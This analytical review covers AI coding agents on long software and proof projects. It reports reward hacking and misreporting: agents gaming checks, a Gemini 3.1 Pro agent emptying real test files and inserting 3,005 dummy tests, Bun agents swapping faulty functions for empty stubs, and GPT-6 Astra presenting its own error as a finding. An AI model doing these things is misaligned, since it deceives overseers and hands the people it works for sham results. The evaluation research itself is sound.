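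Failures from running out of time are harder to interpret. Ten hours is little for a project that would take a person 400, even for a fast agent, and an employer could let the agent continue. But runs that used more tokens weren't more successful. Within each project, the fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. Some agents also got stuck, repeating the same command as many as 877 times in a row. With Claude Code, the pass rate fell from 41.9% in runs with the shortest streaks of repetition to 3.2% in those with the longest. A struggling agent tends to repeat itself and use more tokens, so neither result shows that the extra work caused the failures. Still, both suggest that more time alone would turn only some of these failures into passes.

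The same caution applies to compaction, in which the harness summarises the history of a run. With Terminus 2, a harness that works with many models, none of the 71 runs with compaction passed, compared with 8.9% of those without it. The summaries may have lost something important, but harder runs also last longer and so are more likely to need a summary.

Agents took at least one step towards gaming the checks in 13.8% of the 1,300 runs, for example by looking for a stored solution or drafting a way around a test. In 10.2% of runs, they submitted work that contained such a bypass. The audit found 132 of these submissions and the checks caught them all, though the audit could have missed tricks that left no trace. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%.

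The most elaborate attempts to cheat came when the work looked too hard to do honestly. One project is to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for managing large groups of servers, in the programming language Rust. The reference version has about 216,000 lines of code, and a solution must pass at least 3,000 tests. After about 25 steps, an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded that the job wasn't feasible. It then wrote a build script that would empty the real test files and insert 3,005 dummy tests after the grading program had restored the originals. In a similar run, the agent's reasoning included the sentence "Thankfully, it's automated grading."

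Few companies protect an ordinary project against an agent that games its checks. A manager who left the agent alone for a week and looked only at the test report would see 3,005 passes. Attempts to game the checks also used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same project, so the fake would be finished sooner and cost less. Honest agents also vary in reliability, but their failed tests can be taken at face value.

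### Whether agents get worse as the work goes on

SWE-Marathon shows that agents often fail long projects, but it can't show how much the length contributed. A long project has more steps than a short one, and those steps may be harder in themselves. The accumulated history may also make each step harder, because the agent has to deal with a longer record and build on its own earlier mistakes.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to separate these explanations. The tester divides a long job into stages and has the same agent attempt each one from a prepared starting point at which the earlier stages are already complete. Multiplying the success rates gives an expected success rate for the whole job. The agent then does the job from beginning to end, and the tester compares the two rates by taking a logarithm:

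horizon residual = ln(expected success rate / observed success rate)

Suppose an agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each 80% of the time when it starts from correct code. Its expected success rate for all four is 41%. If it completes all four 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, which means it succeeds about a quarter as often as expected. The residual would be zero if the agent succeeded as often as expected, and negative if it succeeded more often, perhaps because it found and repaired its own mistakes.

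*Benchmarking the Residual* is a proposal and contains no new measurements. Peng and colleagues reviewed the existing studies and found none that made the full comparison, although two came close. So there is still no general answer to whether long tasks fail more often than results on matched short tasks would predict.

ChainSWE is a set of 304 bugs from 54 software projects, arranged in 100 chains of about three bugs each on average. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each repair from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. The bugs and their order were the same, so the difference comes from what the agents had done to the code. Of the 663 failures on later bugs in the continuous runs, 318 were on bugs that the same agents could fix from correct code. This is good evidence that early mistakes spoil later work, even in short chains.

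In the second study, SWE-Milestone, agents score about 80% or more on separate stages of software development when each stage begins from a clean version of the code, but the best score for continuous work is 38%. On one project, one combination of model and harness dropped from 93% to 21%.

Compounding failures could explain a gap that large. The benchmark has 98 stages in seven projects, an average of 14 each. Suppose an agent had an 80% chance of completing each stage it reached in a 14-stage project, and one failure blocked all later stages. It would complete 27% of the stages on average, even if its ability never declined. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because in real projects an agent could still complete some later stages after a failure. But the drop from 80% to 38% doesn't by itself show that agents get worse over time.

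Peng and colleagues also describe a more controlled experiment on a simple artificial task, which varied the number of errors in a model's previous answers while keeping the format and the point in the task the same. More errors in the history led to less accurate answers afterwards. The experiment doesn't measure how large the effect would be in a real software project, but it gives a reason why a fresh session can help, as long as the saved files are sound.

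A proper measurement would be expensive, because it takes many attempts and a single attempt at a SWE-Marathon project can cost hundreds of dollars. If an agent finishes a job 10% of the time, five full attempts will all fail 59% of the time, and the residual then can't be calculated. With five attempts at each of the four repairs and five at the whole job, Peng and colleagues' approximate formula gives a standard error as large as the residual. Cutting the error to a quarter of that would take about 80 attempts at each. The scoring also has to be accurate. One audit that Peng and colleagues cite found that AI judges disagreed with the official result in 1.4% of runs when people had written tests for the purpose, but in 32.4% when the tests came from the original code change.

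The ChainSWE result may be more useful to a company than a precise residual, because it suggests that an engineer who reviewed and corrected the code after each repair could prevent many of the later failures. The agent's work would then be much more reliable, but it would depend on an engineer's help.

### Partial progress in failed runs

SWE-Marathon's headline rate counts the compiler that passed 778 of 780 visible tests the same as one that compiles nothing. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead divides its 46 tasks into smaller parts and gives credit for each part. The tasks include software engineering, repeating scientific experiments, checking collections of images and playing games. Seventeen models attempted them, usually for at most 90 minutes, so the results are better evidence of how runs fail than of what would happen in a week.

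Only 50 of the 782 runs (6.4%) passed, meaning they scored at least 95%. Another 241 achieved almost nothing. The remaining 491 made partial progress, including 90 that scored between 75% and 95%. The best model, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3% of its tasks and had a perfect score on 19.6%.

Scores were low partly because the tasks were meant to be hard. Li and colleagues repeatedly ran another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on the tasks and adjusted them until they were hard but still possible. SWE-Marathon's organisers also selected tasks for difficulty. A company's ordinary projects aren't selected this way, so agents might do better on them than on benchmark tasks of the same length.

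Of the unsuccessful runs that Li and colleagues classified, 79% ran out of time. Most of these weren't close to finishing, and each model's timed-out runs had an average score between 10% and 35%. Many agents had taken a long series of sensible steps without producing a finished result. A longer limit would probably have helped some of them, and because the limit is so short, the benchmark rewards speed as much as persistence.

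Agents chose to stop in another 19%. In 14 of these runs, the agent had scored at least 75% and evidently considered the task complete. Seven models stopped on the same task with scores of 80% to 87% and about 20 minutes left. Such agreement would be unlikely if their mistakes were independent, so something in the task probably led them all to overlook similar requirements. In that case, having one model check another's work would have helped less than the retry arithmetic implies.

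Projects that score 85% can need very different amounts of work to finish. An engineer might fix the last two failures in the compiler in an hour, or might discover that the design can't support some feature of the language. To find out, the engineer would have to understand code that the agent wrote. Partial credit is a good early sign that a model is improving, because a small gain in ability can turn near misses into passes. It is a much weaker guide to how much human work an unfinished project would save.

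### Specifications that never change

Most of SWE-Marathon's projects copy existing software or implement a published standard. If an agent building the Slack copy is unsure how a feature should behave, the original product usually provides an answer. The requirements are set before the agent starts and don't change. In an ordinary five-day project, a customer might try an early version on Wednesday and ask for something that makes Tuesday's database design unsuitable. An agent can get a perfect score on a fixed project without having to handle such a change.

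The hidden tests also check the program only as it stands when the agent finishes. They can show that the chat service survives a crash, but not whether another engineer could add a feature to it six months later. Peng and colleagues mention one benchmark, SlopCodeBench, that comes closer to measuring this because agents must repeatedly extend their own programs. No agent completed any of its 36 problems, and the structure of the code deteriorated in 77% of runs. Cognition reports similar weaknesses in Devin, including trouble inferring what users want, respecting unstated constraints and anticipating the long-term consequences of a change. When this happens, people have to intervene.

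None of these runs lasted several days. SWE-Marathon's limit was ten hours, and Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes another benchmark of very long tasks with a limit of only 20. The projects would take a person a long time, but an agent with a 20-hour limit never has to resume its work on the fourth day, after colleagues have changed other parts of the system.

A user could also have helped, but these tests don't include one. An agent that is unsure about a requirement can't ask anyone, and if it stops at 778 of 780 tests, nobody tells it to continue. It would take a person a minute to answer the question or tell the agent to keep going. The run would no longer count as unaided, but for an engineer deciding whether to delegate the work, a project that needs a minute of help is very different from one that fails.

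## AI work graded by the people who would use it

Code can pass every test and still be unfit to use, so open-source projects apply a stricter standard. Anyone may propose a change, but maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official code. The nearest equivalent in an ordinary office is a manager deciding whether to accept an employee's work.

### Passing the tests in 2025

In August 2025, METR published a study of 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the written request and the code as it stood before the human developer's change. METR then ran the developer's tests for that change, which the agent hadn't seen.

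The agent passed all the tests on 38% of the tasks, roughly in line with its time horizon of about an hour. METR's researchers also read 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that a maintainer could merge none of them without substantial further work.

Of the four submissions that passed the tests, none included adequate tests of its own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. Three broke the project's formatting or similar rules, although the agent was told to run any formatting checks. Two had other problems that would make the code hard to read or maintain, and one had an error in its main functionality that the tests missed. The 11 submissions that failed the tests had faults other than functional errors at similar rates, so passing was little indication of the quality of the rest of the work.

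One task was to write a function that extracts part of a text without splitting emoji and other characters that computers store as several codes. The agent's function behaved the same as the human developer's, but it was longer, didn't use an existing function that would have done part of the job, and checked its inputs unnecessarily. It also lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

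Four test-passing submissions are a small sample. Even if a quarter of such changes were fit to merge, a sample of four would include none that were about 32% of the time. The two projects also have higher standards than many companies, and the harness was basic. The result no longer reflects current ability, since the models of late 2026 are far stronger. The list of faults is still useful, because a model can get much better at passing tests without learning what a particular team expects of its documentation.

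### Changes that maintainers turned down

The judges in that study were METR's researchers, who don't maintain either project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real open-source projects. The changes covered 95 of those problems and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All but 31 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests.

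The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human changes. Some of those rejections probably reflect differences of taste between maintainers, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. Before this adjustment, METR's figures imply that the maintainers accepted about 38% of the AI changes that passed the tests. After it, about half of those changes still counted as rejected.

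Maintainers rejected some changes because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and others because they broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the original problem. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes reached roughly that level. The models still scored only about half as high as they had on the automatic tests.

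The faults became milder over time. Maintainers accepted hardly more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of Opus 4's changes failed only on code quality, whereas the older model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rate was rising about ten percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference largely disappeared when METR counted only models that had been the best at their release.

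Acceptance rates like these could make a model's time horizon much shorter when users judge its work instead of tests. Suppose that users would accept 55% of test-passing work, close to the adjusted figure in METR's study, regardless of the task's length. To produce acceptable work half the time, an agent would have to pass the tests 91% of the time. A model with a test-based 50% horizon of 27 hours, more than three working days, would reach that pass rate at tasks of about 1.6 hours if its pass rate fell with task length as GPT-5's does, or about 20 minutes if it fell as Claude Opus 4.6's does. Maintainers may well accept more than 55% of current models' test-passing code, so these figures aren't estimates for today's models.

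The human-written versions of these changes averaged about 17 lines. Several days of engineering can produce thousands of lines, and a reviewer could object to any of them.

### Epoch AI's test of its own jobs

Maintainers judge code, but most jobs that people expect AI to take over also involve other work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own employees' tasks, and its *How close is AI to taking my job* explains why it didn't rely on existing benchmarks. OpenAI's GDPval consists of realistic job tasks that hundreds of experts helped to prepare, and models overtook humans on it soon after its release. Yet when Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, tried to hand over some work tasks in February 2026, the models failed them all. Ho expected models to succeed at these tasks by the end of the decade.

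Epoch then built a larger test. The round it published in October had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research project design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch gave each of six models its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

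In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch graded AI models' work against the requirements it would apply to an employee's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean Epoch is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones.

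In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including the newest from Anthropic and the newest from OpenAI. None met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, again graded by hand. If the tasks and grading were the same as in October, Anthropic's best score rose 17 points between two reports less than four weeks apart, while OpenAI's did not change.

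No model succeeded on any task, but this result understates what models can do because Epoch removes tasks they can complete. Hong and colleagues had already removed a task that involved making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A test that drops each task once a model masters it will tend to show models failing, even as they take over more of the organisation's work.

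Two Claude models also reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, according to Hong. That is below what Epoch expects of its employees, but a company that already pays contractors for such analyses and has an employee check them could replace the contractors with an agent and keep the check.

### Faults of judgement

The models were strongest on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Hong found that in research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. Similarly, METR's employees judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

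In an experiment from the October round, such a fault spoiled otherwise competent work. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small trial of other AI models, but it set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. According to Hong and colleagues, it presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code ran and the numbers were real, so a test that checked only whether the experiment finished would have passed it. If an agent made this mistake on the first day of an unattended project, it could spend the rest of the week investigating a weakness that didn't exist.

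Claude Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a chart, even though Epoch had supplied many examples of its house style. An Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one. A similar problem occurs in software when a settings page offers every possible option because nobody decided which ones customers need.

The models also preferred their own output to better human work. Of the faults Hong identified, this may be the most serious for long unattended runs, because an agent that can't recognise better work has little reason to revise its own.

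### Two models with the same benchmark score

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are 17 points apart on Epoch's tasks, even though they roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Claude Fable 5.2 an index score of 174, a record at the time. An employer choosing between the models by their index scores would have had no reason to expect that gap.

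An overall score can hide large differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows this for the previous pair of models. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index, partly because of a record 170 in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering benchmarks.

The choice of tasks matters just as much when they resemble real jobs. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they call it bad at software engineering. Epoch's results therefore don't show that Claude Fable 5.2 is the better worker in general, though they do show that a benchmark score is a poor substitute for trying a model on an employer's actual work.

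### Small samples, strict graders and single attempts

All of these studies are small. METR's study used four maintainers from three projects, and Epoch's October round had 11 tasks from one organisation with unusual work. The Remote Labor Index provides a broader check by testing agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video editing, data analysis and web development. People compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. When the index began, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

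Those models are older than the ones in Epoch's November test, and much of the work has nothing to do with software. But different judges, using different tasks, also found that models usually fell short of a professional standard and were improving fast. The freelance projects may overstate how well the agents would handle whole jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the tasks in this index and two similar benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't mean that AI could automate an entire profession.

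A better objection is that the grading was strict. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human changes that their projects had once merged, and Epoch's employees might not score 100% either if a colleague graded their first drafts without knowing who wrote them. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every model submission if a person had handed it in. But rejection and revision are very different outcomes, and most offices routinely revise people's drafts. A new employee whose draft scored 82% might get a page of comments without anyone doubting the decision to hire them.

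An employee would revise their work in response to review comments, but the models had no chance to. For this reason, METR says that its results don't show a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and that better instructions might solve many of the code quality problems. A single attempt is the right test of whether a model can work unaided, but it is too harsh a test of whether one could replace an engineer, since engineers also get their work reviewed.

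A second attempt would help with some faults more than others. A reviewer can point out missing documentation in one sentence, and a team can put its formatting rules into an automatic check that the agent must pass before submitting. The faulty experiment is harder to correct through feedback, because the reviewer would first have to suspect the result, look through the settings and find the output limit, which is most of the difficult work.

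### The time left after review and repair

The 2025 study has enough figures to estimate how much of an engineer's time these faults take. The original developers took an average of 78 minutes per task. METR's researchers, not the original developers, roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair a submission that had passed the tests, and an average of 42 minutes across all 15. That implies about 48 minutes for those that had failed. Suppose an engineer also spends 10 minutes writing the request and 15 minutes reviewing the result. The table gives the engineer's time in minutes for each outcome.

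| Outcome | Request and review | Repair or rewriting | Total | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to merge | 25 | 0 | 25 | 53 |
| Passes the tests but needs repair | 25 | 26 | 51 | 27 |
| Fails the tests and needs repair | 25 | 48 | 73 | 5 |
| Engineer discards it and starts again | 25 | 78 | 103 | −25 |

If repairs took 42 minutes, METR's average, the engineer would spend 67 minutes on each task and save 11 minutes, or 14%, even though the agent would have written nearly all the code.

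A better model would save much more time, but the amount would depend on whether its failed changes could be repaired as well as on how often it succeeded. If half of its changes were ready to merge and the rest needed 26 minutes of repair, the engineer would save an average of 40 minutes per task. If the engineer had to discard the other half instead, the average saving would drop to 14 minutes.

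This arithmetic helps explain why experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it in early 2025, a result that surprised METR. The best models at the time could already solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, judged by the benchmark's tests. In the table, the time lost on one discarded attempt offsets nearly all the time saved on a change that passed its tests but needed repair.

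If the same proportions held for a 40-hour task, an engineer would spend about 13 hours repairing a version that had passed its tests, and save about 14 hours overall. The saving would be larger if the engineer could hand most of the repairs back to the agent, and could disappear if the agent had chosen a bad design at the start.

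## Large software projects that agents finished over days or weeks

In 2026, engineers used agents to finish several software projects larger than most of those in SWE-Marathon, where agents usually failed. These projects are the best evidence that AI can sustain engineering work for days or weeks. In most of them, unlike in SWE-Marathon, a person stepped in when the work went wrong.

### Translating Bun into Rust

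Bun is a tool for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing this had become a major source of crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. In May 2026, Sumner had agents translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, which took 11 days.

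Sumner (2026) describes the project in detail in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, but is not a neutral source. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the agents did much of the work with a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner decided that they would translate the whole program at once, because a gradual rewrite would need temporary code to connect the two languages. He also decided that they would copy the structure of the Zig code as closely as possible and leave improvements for later. Every new file therefore had an original to compare it with. Bun's existing tests were written in TypeScript, so they could check the new version too.

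Sumner then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents also worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and saved the answers in a table for later agents to consult. Sumner read both documents and tried the method on three files before starting the agents on all 1,448.

About 50 workflows ran over the 11 days, with up to 64 agents working at once. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote or repaired some code, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. This may have countered the leniency that another Anthropic engineer had found in agents that check work. One reviewer noticed that new code, which had compiled and looked plausible, would free memory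 that a library was still using and would later free again.

The agents drafted the code faster than they got it working. On 4 May, the first full day of writing, they saved changes that added nearly 800,000 lines, but none of the code worked yet. Early on 6 May the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among 64 agents. After fixing those, the agents got the program to start, then to run single test files, and then to run the whole suite on Bun's test servers. At first 972 test files failed there, but two days later only 23 did. On 14 May all the tests passed on six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged the new code.

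Without the compiler and the tests, the port would almost certainly have failed. If each of the 1,448 files had a 99% chance of being right at the first attempt, independently of the others, the chance of getting them all right would be about one in two million. The agents didn't have to get everything right at the first attempt, because they could use the checks to find which pieces to repair.

The checks also split much of the port into short jobs. The 16,000 errors came to about 250 per agent, and an agent fixing one probably rarely needed to know what had happened three days earlier. In METR's terms, this was closer to a thousand one-hour problems than to one thousand-hour task. Some of the work was harder to divide. Bun's Zig code compiled as a single unit, and Sumner wanted about 100 separate packages, so agents had to plan across the whole program to avoid circular dependencies.

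### What Sumner did during the 11 days

Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the workflows and reading their output, and usually responded to problems by having Claude change the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, about two minutes into the first full run, agents sharing one copy of the code began using Git commands that interfered with each other's unsaved changes. Sumner banned those commands and later split the agents across four copies.

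When Sumner asked for code that compiled, the agents took this as permission to replace faulty functions with empty ones, and they wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and within a few hours the agents had stopped. The tests would probably have exposed the empty functions eventually, but by then other agents might have built on them.

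Some of the problems came from the server rather than the code. Sumner had forgotten to raise the disk speed on the rented server, so a single slow search could freeze all work for minutes. Some tests start about 10,000 processes or write gigabytes to disk, and the machine crashed several times even after Sumner limited what they could use. Before merging, Sumner checked that the tests were really running and tried some commands by hand.

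The port therefore succeeded only with human help, although one person kept dozens of agents productive for 11 days. Sumner thinks the same work would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. Few people are better placed to judge, but Sumner's employer sells the model. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or $55,000 for each of the three engineer-years in Sumner's estimate. These figures exclude Sumner's time and the repairs after the merge.

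### Defects after the merge

Bun's test suite was unusually thorough, with 60,624 tests on Linux that made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted tests to make the port pass. The port still introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team had fixed by July.

Most of the bugs came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked a result also added a file to a list. Zig runs such a line in every version of a program, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive. As a result, the development version worked, but in the released version some web pages no longer updated properly as users edited them.

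Another fault shows how work can be lost between stages of a long project. An agent gave a storage setting a temporary value of 64 instead of the original 2,048, and noted in a comment that the proper value would come in a later phase. It never did, and no test caught the omission. The lower value cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects reached the new limit and crashed.

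By July, the rewrite had also fixed 128 bugs that users could reproduce in the old version. Claude Code had been running on the new version since 17 June and started 10% faster on Linux. Willison (2026), a software developer, examined a copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that wasn't yet public. A widely used product had therefore relied on the translated code for weeks, although it probably uses only some of Bun's features.

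Preparing Bun for a general release took much longer than 11 days. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, points out that by 27 July, more than ten weeks after the merge, the Rust version still had no numbered release. Bun's longest previous gap between releases since late 2022 had been about six weeks. The backlog of changes proposed by Bun's automated account also grew from 1,277 on 9 July to 2,475 on 27 July, or by about 67 a day. This growth suggests that agents were proposing changes faster than the team could accept or reject them, although the backlog isn't a count of defects, since a proposal may be an improvement or a duplicate.

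### GitHub's Copilot runtime

*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how GitHub replaced the Copilot runtime, the harness behind its coding agent, piece by piece, moving it from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub says a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub added the new code in 128 separate changes while it kept releasing new versions of the product. The changes averaged about nine a week and more than 6,000 lines each. Code in Rust and the old language ran side by side during the move, and the team used automated tests and human review.

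The piecemeal method addresses a common problem with rewrites. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years because colleagues keep adding features to the old program and the new one has to catch up. Bun's port was too quick for this to matter much, but GitHub's took 14.5 weeks, and the team kept expanding the runtime throughout.

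GitHub promoted its migration of the Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) considers that true only in a narrow sense. Stephen Toub led the port and agents wrote most of the code, but teammates built the parts that let other programs use the new runtime. They also reviewed the code, though no human read all 800,000 lines. In GitHub's own tests, the new runtime was three to six times faster when it ran as a separate program, and up to 21 times faster in an optional mode that ran it inside another program.

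The 14.5 weeks and the token bill of roughly $120,000 come from GitHub's records. The time the project would have taken without agents is an estimate, because nobody timed a team doing the same port by hand. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub as saying that it would have needed a whole team for a year or two. That could mean five engineer-years for a team of five working one year, or 20 for a team of ten working two, so the implied savings could differ greatly. The time can't be worked out from the number of lines either, since a person might have written a shorter program.

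### Rebuilding programs without their source code

Bun's agents could read the source code of the program they were translating. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, agents have to rebuild a program without reading its source code, so they must design the new program's structure themselves. They can run the original, read its documentation and use a set of example tests (Epoch AI's summary of the rules, reposted in Backlist, 2026).

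The 25 programs include file utilities, compression tools, cryptography software and interpreters for programming languages. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* requires each rebuilt program to produce exactly the same output as the original on a set of tests, some of which the agent never sees. The agent has no internet access or human help, but it gets far more time and money than most benchmarks allow. One run of one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

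Epoch AI's main example is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees, with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 working hours. This estimate is very uncertain, but even its lower end is well above the 12-hour horizon that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model in the series.

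The best rebuilt versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which strictly counts as a failure. The test they failed covered an unusual case in a command for changing dates. Epoch AI reasonably treats the result as nearly perfect, and a user might never encounter the fault.

Models did worse on the benchmark as a whole. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had the top score, 56%, and that every model failed the most complex tasks. So an agent can work without help for more than two weeks, but running for a long time doesn't mean it will finish. Progress has been fast, though. Import AI (2026) quotes the benchmark's developers as saying the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

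The original programs are open source, so models may have seen their code in training. Epoch AI checked for signs that models had memorised it. Agents rebuilt several programs with no such signs and failed on others that had them, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the successes, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped. For the current leaderboard, Epoch AI has dropped the small programs and keeps some of the larger ones private. Each attempt can last up to seven days and use up to ten billion tokens, and the benchmark isn't yet fully solved.

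### Two very long proofs

Automatic checks are even stricter for mathematical proofs. Lean is a programming language in which people or agents write proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Writing an existing proof in Lean is like translating software, except that a published proof leaves out many steps that readers can fill in.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. One Anthropic researcher, Tianyi Peng, ran the project, which used dozens of agents according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic reported that Claude agents formalized Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had been leading a human effort to formalize the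 proof since 2024. Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Claude followed a published 1995 account of the original proof.

According to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, the agents made some early progress but lost track of the project as it grew. Peng's team then moved them to a platform that Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had built. The platform represents a proof as a map that shows which theorems agents have proved and how the theorems depend on each other. An agent could therefore choose its next task from the map without having to remember the whole project. People gave fairly little mathematical guidance, but they made an important contribution by changing how the agents coordinated.

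The second, longer proof is of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the building blocks of finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is roughly 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a 43.1-million-line version in Lean.

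*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and includes the plan they gave the agents at the start. The project also exposed a flaw in one of the published arguments. Lean requires every step to be proved, so the flaw could not be passed over, and the finished proof had to take a different route at that point.

### What the projects have in common

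The table compares the five projects. The 14.5 weeks for the Copilot runtime is calendar time, and agents may not have worked throughout it.

| Project | Running time | Agents | Human role | Automatic check | Goal fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun port | 11 days | Up to 64 | One engineer planned the work, monitored it and changed the workflows | Rust compiler and existing tests | Yes, to match the Zig version |
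| Copilot runtime | 14.5 weeks | Several (no published number) | One engineer led, and colleagues reviewed code and built connecting parts | Automated tests | Partly, since the team kept adding features |
| gotree in MirrorCode | 14 hours | One model | None during the run | Original program and example tests, then hidden tests | Yes |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | Dozens | One researcher ran the project and gave limited guidance | Lean | Yes |
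| Finite simple groups | 24 days | Dozens | Engineers and mathematicians supplied a plan and directed the agents | Lean | Yes, though one argument needed replacing |

These results can be read as evidence that agents can now work on their own for long periods. Claude Opus 4.7 designed and built nearly all of gotree without help. In the Bun port, agents caught errors that the compiler had missed, so they weren't relying on automatic checks alone. Many of Sumner's interventions were rules that a harness could apply from the start next time, such as banning certain Git commands, so a similar port might need much less human attention.

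The evidence better fits the other reading, that agents have so far achieved autonomy only where a reference program or a checker could be used to correct their errors. All five projects had such a check, and Bun's tests had missed its known faults. On Epoch AI's office tasks, which had no comparable check, every model fell short of the standard for employees. Those tasks also differ from software ports in other ways, so the contrast doesn't prove that the checks made the difference.

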